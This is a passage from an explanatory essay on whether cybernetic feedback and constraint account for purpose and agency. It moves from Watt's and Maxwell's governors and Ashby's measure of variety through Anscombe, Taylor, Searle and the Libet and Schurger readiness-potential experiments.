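# Purpose and agency without a central mind: feedback and constraint accounts in cybernetics

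## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Cybernetics is the study of systems in which the effects of an action alter what the system does next. Mathematicians, engineers, physiologists and anthropologists developed it in the 1940s. Some of them proposed that behaviour that looks purposeful can arise from feedback loops that correct errors and from constraints that rule out other outcomes, without a central controller that holds the goal and gives orders. Teleology is the explanation of a thing or an act by the end it serves, and philosophers have argued for some eighty years over whether cybernetics explained it or only described something else.

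A steam engine driving a row of machines in a mill is about the plainest example of the problem. Without a governor, the engine would speed up when workers disconnected half the machines, because the load would drop while the steam supply stayed the same. It would slow down when they reconnected them. With a centrifugal governor, a device that James Watt adapted from windmills in 1788, the engine stays near one speed all day without anyone touching the steam valve. The question is what, if anything, is steering the engine.

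### How the governor works

507 Movements' *Movement 161*, an entry in a catalogue of mechanical devices, shows the layout. The engine turns an upright spindle through a pair of gears. Two arms hang from the spindle, each with a heavy ball at its end, and the arms move a slide that works a valve in the steam pipe. If the load falls, the engine and spindle speed up, and the balls swing further out. As the balls rise, they pull up the slide, which partly closes the valve, so less steam reaches the cylinder and the engine slows. If the load grows, the engine slows, the balls sink, and the valve opens, so more steam reaches the cylinder and the engine speeds up.

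The engine's speed moves the balls, the balls move the valve, the valve sets the flow of steam, and the steam sets the speed. A circuit is a closed path of causes like this one, in which the effects of a change return to where the change began. The engine's speed at any moment is both a cause and an effect of the valve's position.

Negative feedback controls behaviour by using the difference between the present state and a goal state, called the reference value, to reduce that difference. "Negative" refers only to the sign of the correction, which opposes the error. If the slide is connected the wrong way round, so that a faster engine opens the valve, the feedback is positive and the engine keeps speeding up.

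The physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors* (1868), put the loop into an equation. With v for the engine's speed, it reads:

M · dv/dt = P − R − F(v − V)

M measures how hard the machine is to speed up or slow down, P is the driving power and R the resistance of the load. V is what Maxwell called the normal velocity, and it is the reference value. F is the strength of the correction for each unit of error. When the engine has settled, its speed no longer changes, the left side is zero, and

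v = V + (P − R)/F

If the normal velocity V is 100 turns a minute and the driving power exceeds the resistance by 10 units, the engine settles at 105 turns with F at 2, and at 101 with F at 10. Raising F reduces the error but never removes it. For this reason Maxwell wanted to call such devices moderators, and the Clerk Maxwell Foundation points out that Watt's flying balls are strictly a moderator too. A governor in Maxwell's narrower sense also adds up the error over time. Its correction keeps growing while the engine runs too fast and reverses when the engine runs too slow, so the machine can settle only at V.

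In one of the governors that Maxwell analysed, it is unusually easy to see what sets the reference value, V. The Cavendish Laboratory's *Fleeming Jenkins' centrifugal governor* records that Fleeming Jenkin, an engineer, used this governor to steady the spinning coil in the experiments that fixed the value of the ohm. A constant weight pulls against the friction of the spinning part, and a heavier weight gives a higher normal velocity. The normal velocity also drifts a little with the state of the rubbing surfaces, which Maxwell counted as a defect. The reference value in Jenkin's governor is therefore set by friction and by a weight that a person chose.

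A loop can also fail to reach its reference value. Maxwell showed that a disturbance in a governed machine can grow or shrink, either steadily or in oscillations, and that the machine is useful only if the disturbance shrinks. When Jenkin adjusted his governor to correct more and more rapidly, it eventually broke into what Maxwell called a "dancing motion", and the main shaft jerked along with it. To prevent this, Maxwell recommended adding drag by hanging the weight in a viscous liquid. Whether the engine keeps its speed therefore depends on the relative strengths of its parts.

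### Constraint and information

The cybernetic proposal has two halves, feedback and constraint. A constraint is anything that rules out alternatives to what happened, or makes some less likely than others. Gregory Bateson, an English anthropologist who joined the cyberneticians early, called this a "restraint". In a 1967 essay quoted in Interconnected's *Transformation in Cybernetic Explanation* (2003), he wrote that causal explanation is usually positive, while cybernetic explanation is always negative. We explain a billiard ball's movement positively when we say that another ball hit it at a certain angle. To explain it negatively, we start from the other things that could have happened and ask why they did not.

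In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) showed how to measure constraint. He defined the "variety" of a set as the number of distinguishable elements in it, or as the base-2 logarithm of that number, measured in bits. A set of two distinguishable elements has a variety of 1 bit, a set of four has 2 bits, and each further doubling adds 1 bit. A constraint exists when the variety under one condition is smaller than the variety under another.

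Ashby's example of constraint was the British traffic light. It has three lamps, each lit or unlit, so if they varied independently there would be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, or 3 bits. The signal shows only four: red, red with yellow, green, and yellow alone. Four combinations make 2 bits, so the constraint removes 1 bit. Because of this constraint, a driver who sees red and yellow lit together knows that green is unlit without looking at it.

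Information, in the technical sense, is the reduction of possible alternatives, and is also measured in bits. The amount of information in a message therefore depends on what the alternatives were. Ashby imagined two soldiers, prisoners in different countries, whose wives each receive the words "I am well". One country lets its prisoners choose among "well", "slightly ill" and "seriously ill"; the other permits only "well". In both cases, it is also possible that no message arrives. The same words therefore give the first wife 2 bits, by excluding three of four alternatives, and the second wife 1 bit, by excluding one of two. This count treats all alternatives alike. Claude Shannon's measure, which engineers adopted, also accounts for their probabilities, and it agrees with the count when the probabilities are equal. Bateson later used "information" more broadly, for any difference that makes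 a difference, which requires a receiver to whom the difference matters.

Ashby concluded that variety is not an intrinsic property of a set, and that an exact statement of it may have to specify the observer. For example, a semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions, has 64 combinations for an observer who can tell the arms apart, but only 36 for one who is too far away to do so.

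One of his exercises connects the two halves of the proposal. Someone reads the temperatures of a room and a thermostatically controlled water bath seven times, to the nearest degree. The room's readings are 65, 62, 68, 63, 62, 59 and 61, which include six different values. The bath's reading is 97 six times and 98 once. A feedback loop keeps the bath's temperature nearly steady. To someone who has only the readings, the loop appears as a constraint, because the bath's temperature could have drifted with the room's but did not.

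Constraint, however, is a broader notion than feedback. Four loose chair legs can move in 24 independent ways, six for each leg, but once a carpenter joins them into a chair, they can only move together, in six ways. The joints constrain the legs without any feedback, and nobody thinks the chair is trying to stay together. Anyone who explains purpose by constraint therefore has to specify which constraints they mean.

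### Goal-directedness, purpose and agency

People use "goal-directedness", "purpose" and "agency" interchangeably in everyday speech, but they need separate meanings here. Goal-directedness is a system's tendency to reach or keep a certain state under varied conditions and disturbances. It describes what the system does, and an engineer can test it by changing the load. Purpose is the end for which something is done. Agency is the capacity to act for goals, rather than merely be acted on by other things.

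Simple cases show the difference between purpose, goal-directedness and agency. A bread knife has a purpose, which is to cut bread, but it isn't goal-directed, because it does nothing by itself to get bread cut. The governed engine is goal-directed and also has a purpose, since it keeps its speed for the sake of the mill, but few people would credit it with agency. Whether purpose is ever more than a sufficiently rich kind of goal-directedness is disputed, so the definitions leave it open.

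A purpose is extrinsic if a maker or user gives it to a thing, as with the knife and the engine, and intrinsic if the thing has it through its own activity. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces this distinction to Aristotle and, in its modern form, to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). Kant thought that organisms and artifacts both have an intricate order that the powers of matter alone would be very unlikely to produce. But organisms grow, repair themselves and reproduce, and no artifact of his day did any of that. He attributed this difference to the way organisms are organised, with each part both a means to the others and an end that the others serve. The mill engine lacks this organisation. Its governor regulates the steam but does nothing to make the boiler, and a cracked spindle stays cracked until a mechanic comes, whereas a cat heals its own scratches.

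Nahas describes the debate but also takes a side in it, arguing that the cyberneticians blurred Kant's distinction and so misunderstood purpose. One can use the distinction to sort cases without accepting that conclusion. A defender of cybernetics may reply that a cat is a much more elaborate arrangement of feedback loops, and that the origin of its reference values is a historical question.

### From anti-aircraft guns to "no located mind"

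Engineers had used feedback for generations before anybody made a general theory of purpose out of it. That theory grew out of work during the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a machine that would use tracking data to work out where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. Ashby remarked that even the best predictor would be useless if an aircraft could jump from any point in the sky to any other. Prediction is possible only because constraints limit how aircraft can move and how individual pilots fly them.

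The predictor was not a success, but the historian of science Andrew Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as a system reducing the gap between the current state of affairs and an intended one. In the predictor's case, this was the gap between the target and the exploding shells. Wiener, Bigelow and the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth published the idea in 1943 and applied it to both machines and animals. Pickering regards this generalisation as the founding step of cybernetics.

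The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation then funded a series of conferences between 1946 and 1953, chaired by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch. Wiener took part, as did the mathematician John von Neumann and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Bateson, so from the beginning the discussions covered societies and minds as well as servomechanisms. In 1947 Wiener's group named the field "cybernetics", from the Greek for steersman. The word "governor" comes from the same Greek word by way of Latin, and Wiener meant the name partly as a tribute to Maxwell's 1868 paper.

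Bateson took the ideas furthest from engineering. The anthropologist Peter Harries-Jones (2003), in *Consciousness, embodiment, and critique of phenomenology in the thought of Gregory Bateson*, summed up the result as "a theory of informational constraint with no located mind". The founders of information theory had deliberately excluded meaning from it. On Harries-Jones's reading, Bateson kept their concepts of feedback and constraint but applied them to messages that mean something to the creatures exchanging them, and he no longer treated conscious purpose as in charge of mental activity.

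The phrase "no located mind" is a commentator's. It means that the mind has no single location, not that there is no mind. This claim is separate from the one about consciousness, since a mind spread over many parts might still be conscious of its aims, and a mind with a single commanding part might not be. Bateson denied both that the mind has a single location and that it is in conscious command. His essay on alcoholism, reprinted in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), criticizes the drinker's belief that he ought to be the "captain of his soul".

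### Five views and what divides them

There are five main answers to the question of where purpose comes from.

- Purpose is the work of a conscious agent, who is aware of an end and plans by it, and anything else that seems purposive either borrows its purpose from such an agent or only resembles one.
- Purpose is behaviour corrected by its own error, so that a machine with the right kind of negative feedback has it as literally as an animal does.
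- Purpose belongs, as mind does, to a whole circuit, which may run through a body, its tools and its surroundings, and no single part of the circuit owns it.
- Purposes belong to systems that maintain themselves, organisms above all, because what such a system does helps to keep that same system in existence.
- Goals are part of an observer's description, and to say that a system has one is to say that treating it so is a good way to predict or explain what it does.

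Some of these views are compatible. One could hold, for instance, that feedback explains goal-directedness but only self-maintenance turns it into purpose. The sharpest disagreements are over two further questions. The first is whether coordinated behaviour needs a central controller, a part that sets the goals and commands the rest. The engine manages without one, but it has only a single speed to keep, while an animal has to feed, flee and mate with the same set of limbs. The second is whether a system must represent its goal, with an inner state that guides behaviour by standing for that goal, or carry some model of the world it acts in. Jenkin's weight helps to fix the machine's speed, but it is much harder to say whether it also stands for that speed.

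## Purpose as the work of a conscious agent

Someone chose the weight in Jenkin's governor because he wanted a coil to spin at a steady speed. If purpose is the work of a conscious agent, the purpose lay in that choice, and the governor only carries it out. This is close to how people ordinarily explain behaviour. In *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, the philosopher Norman Malcolm (1968) contrasted explanations such as "He is running to catch the bus" with an imagined explanation of behaviour in terms of the nervous system. The cyberneticians wanted to replace this view of purpose. The best reason to keep it is that agents do several things that a governor cannot.

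### What agents do that governors do not

A governor needs a reference value before it can correct anything. When a woman who has never run a race decides in January to run a marathon in October, her decision creates the standard she then has to meet. Before she decided, there was no error for a feedback loop to reduce. A defender of feedback may say that a higher loop, perhaps one that regulates her self-esteem, set the marathon as a goal for lower ones, but then we can ask what set the higher loop's goal.

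She can also give up the goal for a reason. If a doctor tells her that the training is ruining her knee, she may decide the race isn't worth the injury and stop. A governed engine can fail to keep its speed because a belt breaks or the steam runs low, but it can't decide that the speed isn't worth keeping.

Agents even pursue things that do not exist. Walter Raleigh sailed to South America in 1595 to look for El Dorado, a city of gold. Because the city did not exist, it could not send out a signal, and there was no distance between it and his ships for him to reduce. His belief that the city was there guided him.

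Agents also know what they are doing in a different way from observers. An engineer has to watch an engine or read a gauge to find out what it is doing. In *Intention*, G. E. M. Anscombe (1957) argued that people know their own intentional actions without observing them. A man sawing a plank can say that he is sawing it without first watching his arm. If he doesn't know that the plank belongs to his neighbour, he is intentionally sawing a plank but not intentionally sawing his neighbour's plank, even though there is only one action. Anscombe's test for an intentional action is whether the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. The question doesn't apply if the agent can truthfully answer, "I didn't know I was doing that."

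Knowing about a movement without observing it is not enough to make it intentional. Anscombe mentions the muscular spasm that people sometimes have as they fall asleep, which they know about without observation but did not intend. She thought intention is special because the knowledge it involves is practical. *Intention* (Thompson, 1998), an encyclopedia article on her book, describes the example she used to explain this. A shopper fills a basket from a list while a detective follows and writes down what goes in. If the basket and the detective's list don't match, the detective corrects his list, whereas the shopper corrects the basket when it doesn't match his own list.

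The governor, however, behaves like the shopper, because it corrects the engine's speed and not the reference value. The direction of correction therefore does not distinguish an agent from a feedback loop. The shopper differs from the governor because he can say why butter is on the list, and can cross it off if he remembers he has some at home.

Philosophers dispute how far this self-knowledge extends. In an example from Donald Davidson, a man presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies and cannot tell whether the last sheet is legible. If it is, he has made ten copies intentionally without knowing he was doing so. *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"* keeps Anscombe's idea that an agent's knowledge is practical, but denies that agents always know without observation what they are intentionally doing. *How We Know What We're Doing* treats the knowledge as an inference from the agent's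 intentions. If that is right, self-knowledge results from having a purpose rather than constituting it.

### Desire, belief and borrowed purpose

The American philosopher Richard Taylor was an early critic of the cyberneticians. His *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) used cases like Raleigh's against the feedback account in the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor had not said what he meant by purpose. He replied that behaviour is purposive when whatever is behaving desires some future state of affairs and believes that behaving in this way will bring it about. A man running for a bus wants to be on it and believes that running will get him there. Raleigh's voyage also fits, because people can want to reach a city that does not exist and believe they know the way.

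Taylor did not require the agent to think about the desire or the belief. If a chair collapses under a man, we may say that he believed it would hold him, even though he had not thought about the chair. Taylor said much the same about desires. This makes the account more plausible for habits and animals, but it also makes machines harder to exclude. If a person can have a belief that shows only in what they do, a thermostat might also be said to believe that the room is cold. Taylor therefore needed an independent test of which things have desires and beliefs.

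In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that causal features of the brain produce intentionality in people and animals, and that running a computer program is never enough to produce it. Intentionality, in philosophy, means being about something, as a belief that it is raining is about the weather. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he passes out answers that convince them he knows the language. He understands no Chinese, although he does everything that a computer running the program would do.

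On this view, machines have only the intentionality that people give them. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university teaching notes, uses the example of a chess computer that "wants" to take a bishop. Any intentionality in that want depends on the intentionality of the programmers. A review in The New York Review of Books of one of Searle's later books argues more generally that we can describe computers as processing information only because their builders made them so that people, who have minds, can interpret them that way.

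In the chess example, the programmers wanted the machine to win, but they may be weaker players than it is and may never have considered taking that bishop. At most, they gave it the general aim of winning and the meaning of the pieces. The machine's own calculation produced the particular aim of taking the bishop.

Searle's argument about programs also doesn't settle much about governors. A governor runs no program, and it keeps the engine's speed steady whether or not anyone interprets its movements. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* allows that a machine could think if its internal causal powers were equivalent to the brain's. Searle was scornful of the suggestion that thermostats have beliefs, but he left the question of which causal powers matter to later research. His argument therefore doesn't identify what else a feedback system would need in order to think.

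### Three separate theses

Anscombe, Taylor and Searle give different reasons for thinking that purpose takes more than correcting errors. People who defend the agent view often run together three theses:

- The consciousness thesis: nothing acts for a purpose unless it is aware of its aim.
- The inner-state thesis: purposive behaviour comes from an inner state of intending, or from a desire joined to a belief.
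- The command thesis: purposive behaviour requires one part of the system that sets the goals and commands the other parts.

Taylor held the inner-state thesis without the consciousness thesis, since on his account desires and beliefs could be tacit. Searle came closer to combining the two. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he argued that an unconscious state can be intentional only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious.

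Anscombe wrote about intention, but she does not support the inner-state thesis. Eylem Ozaltun quotes the philosopher John McDowell on her "opposition to interiorizing what is known in intention". On this reading, the man with the saw knows that he is cutting a plank, which is something happening in the world and not in his head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a deep opposition between theories that explain intentional action by a mental state and theories that don't.

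The consciousness thesis may be true of only some purposive actions. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) argued that agents do some things without awareness of reasons, and others because they are aware of reasons for doing them. A driver deep in conversation plausibly changes gear without such awareness, but a person is unlikely to move house for a job without it.

The command thesis is independent of the consciousness thesis. A music box's cylinder determines every note without being conscious. The members of a jury can all be aware that they are trying to reach a verdict, even though none of them commands the others.

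### The central executive and the homunculus

In psychology, the best-known form of the command thesis comes from Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's 1974 model of working memory, the capacity to hold a little information in mind while using it, as in mental arithmetic. Baddeley and Hitch gave people two tasks at once, such as rehearsing six digits while judging whether a sentence correctly described the order of two letters. Rehearsing the digits slowed people's answers but caused few extra errors, so it couldn't be using up everything that reasoning needed. The resulting model has one store for speech sounds, another for visual and spatial material, and a "central executive" that directs attention and coordinates the two stores.

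If behaviour is coordinated only because an executive chooses well, something has to explain how the executive chooses well. A second executive inside the first would need a third inside it, and so on. Philosophers call the inner executive a homunculus, or little man, and the argument the homunculus regress. Gilbert Ryle made a similar argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the idea that an act of will lies behind each voluntary movement. Either the act of will is itself voluntary and needs another act of will behind it, or voluntary movements start from something involuntary.

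The review in The New York Review of Books raises the same difficulty for theories that treat the mind as the brain's program. If physical events count as a program only when a mind interprets them, then explaining the mind as a program requires another mind to interpret the brain.

The usual reply, which Daniel Dennett developed in the 1970s, is that the regress stops if each director is made of parts less clever than itself. Suppose an animal's executive has to choose between eating and fleeing. One part could signal hunger, another could signal danger, and a third could let through whichever signal is stronger. The third part only compares two quantities, so it doesn't need to know what is best for the animal. Baddeley took this approach with his own model. He conceded that the central executive was a homunculus, defended it as a marker for problems still to be solved, and in 1996 began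 dividing it into separate abilities, such as coordinating two tasks and attending to one thing while ignoring others.

This answers the regress, but it weakens the command thesis. In the example of the animal, the comparison between hunger and danger determined the goal, and no part chose it as an executive was supposed to. A more modest command thesis is still tenable. A ship can have a captain even though none of the captain's billions of cells knows where the ship is going. Similarly, the brain could have one region whose signals the others follow, however simple that region's components are. Deciding whether it does requires evidence about how control is spread through the brain.

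### Libet's clock

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered the readiness potential, a slow negative shift in voltage at the scalp that appears up to a second or more before a voluntary movement. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) tested the consciousness thesis more directly by asking whether the conscious intention to move appears as early as the readiness potential.

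Libet and colleagues tested six students and could use the data from five. Each student watched a spot of light travel round a dial once every 2.56 seconds. After the first full turn, they could flex the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it, usually with instructions to let the urge arise without planning. They then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active. Libet and colleagues had to average the scalp recordings of 40 movements, lined up on the start of muscle activity, to see the readiness potential.

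The students reported the urge about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. In most of the series without any planning, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active, or about 350 milliseconds before the urge. When the students had planned some of the movements, it began about 800 milliseconds before the urge. In five other series of unplanned movements, it began only about 90 milliseconds before the urge.

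These times depend on how well people can read a clock while attending to their own minds. To test this, Libet and colleagues had the students time a faint pulse to the skin, and they placed it about 50 milliseconds too early on average. Correcting for this error moves the urge closer to the movement and widens the gap between the start of brain activity and the urge. The students also placed the movement itself about 85 milliseconds before the muscle became active. Libet and colleagues suggested that the students were aware of the outgoing command and not of the movement, in which case their reports of "moving" didn't refer to what the experimenters had expected.

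Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a spontaneous voluntary act before the person is aware of deciding on it. They thought consciousness might still veto the movement in the last 150 to 200 milliseconds before it, and their student subjects reported suppressing some urges. They also allowed that consciousness might initiate acts that follow deliberation, since they had not studied such acts.

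Haggard and Libet later stated the inference that if the conscious intention comes after the onset of the readiness potential, it must be a consequence of brain activity rather than the cause of it, and conscious free will cannot exist. But the readiness potential might cause the urge to move, and the urge might then cause the movement. Also, as *The performance of mind* points out, the students had consciously decided to move a finger before any readiness potential began, and only the exact moment was still undecided.

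### Noise and a threshold

Libet's conclusion assumes that the readiness potential marks the start of a decision. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, offered a different explanation. In their model, a person who has agreed to move at some point keeps the activity of the motor system close to the threshold for moving, and random fluctuations determine when it crosses. With x for the level of activity, the change in each short time step dt is

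dx = (I − k·x) dt + noise

I is a steady push that represents the instruction to move sooner or later, and k is a leak that pulls the activity down as it rises. Without noise, x would settle at I/k, which is 0.2 if I is 0.1 and k is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, the push alone never produces a movement, and the person moves only when the noise adds another 0.1.

Because each level depends on the one before it, x drifts up and down slowly. An experimenter who averages x over only the seconds before each crossing will see a gradual rise. Averaging a river's level over the days before each flood would also give a rising curve, even if the river had often risen without flooding. Libet and colleagues had considered random fluctuations as an explanation but dismissed it because they thought something would have to start biasing the fluctuations when the readiness potential began. In the 2012 model,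 nothing has to happen at that point, because the rise comes from the experimenter selecting stretches that end in a movement.

Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task with 16 people. They chose the values of the push, leak and threshold that best fitted how long people waited before moving. The same values closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential, with an r² of 0.96 (1 is a perfect fit).

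Schurger and colleagues also added clicks at unpredictable times and asked people to press a button as soon as they heard one. If motor activity is always drifting, it will sometimes be close to the threshold when a click comes, and the response should then be fast. The voltage in the half-second before the click was indeed more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third. People couldn't have been preparing for a click they couldn't predict, and the researchers excluded the few trials in which someone had been about to move anyway.

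On this account, the decision to move occurs when the activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement. People report feeling the urge at about the same time, so there is no longer a gap in which the brain has decided but the person doesn't know it.

Schurger and colleagues wrote that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous fluctuations, but did not claim to have proved it. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (2023) describes the evidence for the role of fluctuations as still indirect. Brain recordings also vary less from trial to trial before self-initiated actions than before prompted ones. An accumulator model can reproduce this difference if its noise falls before the action, but that fall may itself be a sign of preparation. However, *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* reports that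 the voltage shift is positive, not negative, in about a third of single trials that end in a movement, which is a problem for the view that the negative shift starts the movement. According to *Probing for intentions*, researchers still disagree about what process the readiness potential reflects.

These experiments bear only on a demanding version of the consciousness thesis, in which every voluntary movement starts with a conscious decision to make it at that moment. If Libet was right, this version is false for finger movements with nothing at stake. If Schurger and colleagues are right, the decision and the urge may coincide, but chance helps determine the timing. People could still need to be aware of their general aim, and everyone in both experiments knew they had agreed to move.

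The inner-state thesis also survives. In the accumulator model, the raised level of activity that keeps a person ready to move could be such a state. Testing the command thesis would take a different kind of experiment, because a scalp electrode picks up the summed activity of many cells and can't show whether one part of the brain commands the others.

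## Purpose as behaviour corrected by its own error

Someone who knows nothing about a cat's consciousness can still see that it is trying to catch a mouse. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to base an account of purpose on what such an observer sees. They called any outside event that modifies an object an input, and any change the object produces in its surroundings an output. They left out the object's materials and internal structure, so the same description could apply to a cat or a torpedo.

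### The 1943 classification

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined behaviour broadly, as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, and then narrowed it in four steps.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first divides behaviour into active and passive. In active behaviour, the object supplies the energy for its own output. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, because the energy it uses stays in the air around it.

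"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. For example, a cat chasing a mouse reaches its goal when its jaws close on the mouse.

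Purposeful behaviour may or may not use feedback. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that does, where signals from the goal keep modifying the movement while it is under way. A machine that an engineer aims at a lamp and releases might hit the lamp without being sensitive to light. Its behaviour would then be purposeful but not teleological.

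Behaviour with feedback may or may not be predictive. An amoeba moves towards the current position of whatever it is reacting to, but a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Rosenblueth and colleagues called the cat's behaviour first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. They suggested that people may differ from other mammals partly in the order of prediction their nervous systems can manage, which would allow people, rats and machines to be placed on one scale.

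### The torpedo and the clock

This classification doesn't make every machine purposeful. A roulette wheel has no aim, by design. A clock serves a purpose and moves in an orderly way, but its movement has no final condition, since the hands keep going after they reach twelve. A gun has a use, but someone can fire it at random, so hitting a target isn't part of how it works.

A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is different because it turns when its target ship turns. Rosenblueth and colleagues called such machines intrinsically purposeful. If someone pushes the hands of an ordinary clock forward ten minutes, it stays ten minutes fast, but a clock that corrects itself by radio signal returns to the right time, so it is purposeful in the same sense as the torpedo.

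"Intrinsic" has a weaker meaning here than it did for Kant. The torpedo's own mechanism steers it to the ship, but engineers chose ships as its target, and it does not build or repair itself.

The torpedo also shows how this account avoids the old objection that teleology makes the future cause the present. The rudder responds to the ship's present position, not to a collision that hasn't happened yet, and each turn changes the error that the torpedo will act on next. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, describes this as present causes having present effects, with the causation running in a circle.

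### Two tensions in the paper

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that one may interpret as goal-directed, but they also wrote that the purpose of a voluntary act is "a physiological fact" and not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. When we lift a glass of water, for example, they said we choose to bring it to our mouth but do not choose which muscles to contract or in what order. They thought this was why physiologists couldn't reproduce voluntary action by stimulating the motor areas of the brain. The stimulation triggered the outgoing nerve pathways but not a purpose.

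These two statements are hard to reconcile. If purpose is a physiological fact, an observer can be wrong about it and would have to look inside the organism to check, which their method ruled out. They conceded that their definition was vague but kept the concept because it was useful. Some later philosophers resolved the tension by treating all goals as interpretations.

The second tension is about feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet they also described a class of purposeful behaviour without it. Their example was a frog striking at a fly. The strike is probably over before a nerve signal could travel from the eye through the brain to the muscles and change it.

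Nahas suggests that they used "feedback" in two senses. A signal from the goal has to start any purposeful act, but it continues to correct the act only in teleological behaviour. This reading makes the text more consistent, but a signal that only starts a movement can't indicate the movement's error, so it isn't negative feedback as they defined it. The reading also doesn't account for the machine that can't sense the lamp, because that machine never gets a signal from its goal, although the engineer who aimed it did. A better defence of the frog's case is that the feedback works between strikes, since a frog that misses can aim again.

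### When correction makes the error worse

Feedback can also defeat its own purpose, as the dancing motion of Jenkin's governor showed. Suppose that a loop corrects itself in steps, and that each step removes a fraction k of the error. Then:

next error = (1 − k) × present error

If the error starts at 10 and k is 0.5, it falls to 5, 2.5 and 1.25. If k is 1.5, the loop overshoots but still settles, with errors of −5, 2.5 and −1.25. If k is 2.5, the errors grow to −15, 22.5 and −33.75. Each of these corrections is in the right direction but so large that it leaves a bigger error on the other side. The error shrinks only when k is between 0 and 2.

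Delay makes this worse. If k is 1.2 and each correction uses the current error, the error runs 10, −2, 0.4 and settles quickly. If each correction instead uses the error from one step earlier, the error stays at 10 for a step, because no correction has arrived yet, and then runs −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1. The loop is correcting errors that have already changed, so it sometimes pushes the wrong way.

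Rosenblueth and colleagues imagined a machine that chases a moving light and overshoots, swinging back harder each time. They compared it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum. At rest, such a patient shows no obvious problem. When he tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills.

According to Nahas, Wiener came to this comparison from engineering. He asked Rosenblueth whether there was any disorder in which a patient reaching for something overshoots and goes into uncontrollable oscillation. Rosenblueth immediately said yes, it was called purpose tremor. Feedback theory had led Wiener to expect a disorder that physicians already knew. The resemblance doesn't prove that both failures have the same cause, and Rosenblueth and colleagues only tentatively suggested that the cerebellum's main function is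 to control feedback in purposeful movement.

### Missing goals and multiple goals

Some of Taylor's objections in 1950 were to the definitions. He pointed out that if behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, a still object "behaves" whenever things around it move. He also complained that Rosenblueth and colleagues never defined "correlation", although their definition of a goal depended on it. Better definitions could deal with both complaints.

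Goals that don't exist, like Raleigh's El Dorado, are a more serious problem for the view that purpose requires signals from the goal. A cat may wait for an hour at an empty mousehole, and it is still waiting for a mouse. On that view, neither Raleigh nor the cat was acting purposefully.

Behaviour can also fit several goals equally well. A torpedo that hits a ship has also reached a large piece of steel, the loudest noise in the area and the end of its run. Each is a final condition in which the torpedo stands in a definite relation to something else, so each could count as its goal. We choose the ship because we know that navies use torpedoes to sink ships. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify an inanimate object's goal without referring to human purposes.

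He also thought talk of purpose added nothing in these cases. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) traces the whole dispute to this objection, since ordinary causes, each producing the next, seemed enough to explain everything the cyberneticians had described. Their idea was also not entirely new. Ralph Barton Perry, a Harvard philosopher whose seminars Wiener had attended, had discussed a very similar thesis in 1917, with the thermostat and the engine governor as examples. Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* provisionally defined a purposive action as one determined by its agreement with the agent's expectation, which would exclude the governor because it has no expectations.

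Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their earlier paper. They asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down. They then asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls were steering it instead of a driver.

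The example works well when the target is visible. The man has the same reason to jump aside in either case, and the car will turn after him. But it doesn't cover Taylor's harder cases. A driver might spend all night looking for a man who left town the day before, without receiving any signal from him. Two drivers might also follow the man in exactly the same way, although one means to kill him and the other to frighten him and brake at the last moment. Until the second driver brakes, the behaviour of both is consistent with either goal.

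The philosopher Israel Scheffler took up these problems in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959). An account of goals has to allow for failure, and Barandiaran and Rama make the same point about teleological explanations in general in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. An obvious repair is to define the goal by what the system would do in other circumstances. On this account, the cat at the empty hole is after a mouse because it would catch one if one came out. But the cat might also catch a vole or a large beetle, so the repair increases the number of possible goals.

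Scheffler considered explaining learned behaviour by the learner's past. A baby may cry for its mother because crying has brought her before, even if she is out of the house today. This explains how behaviour can aim at something absent, but it relies on the baby's history rather than a signal from the goal.

### Is feedback itself well defined?

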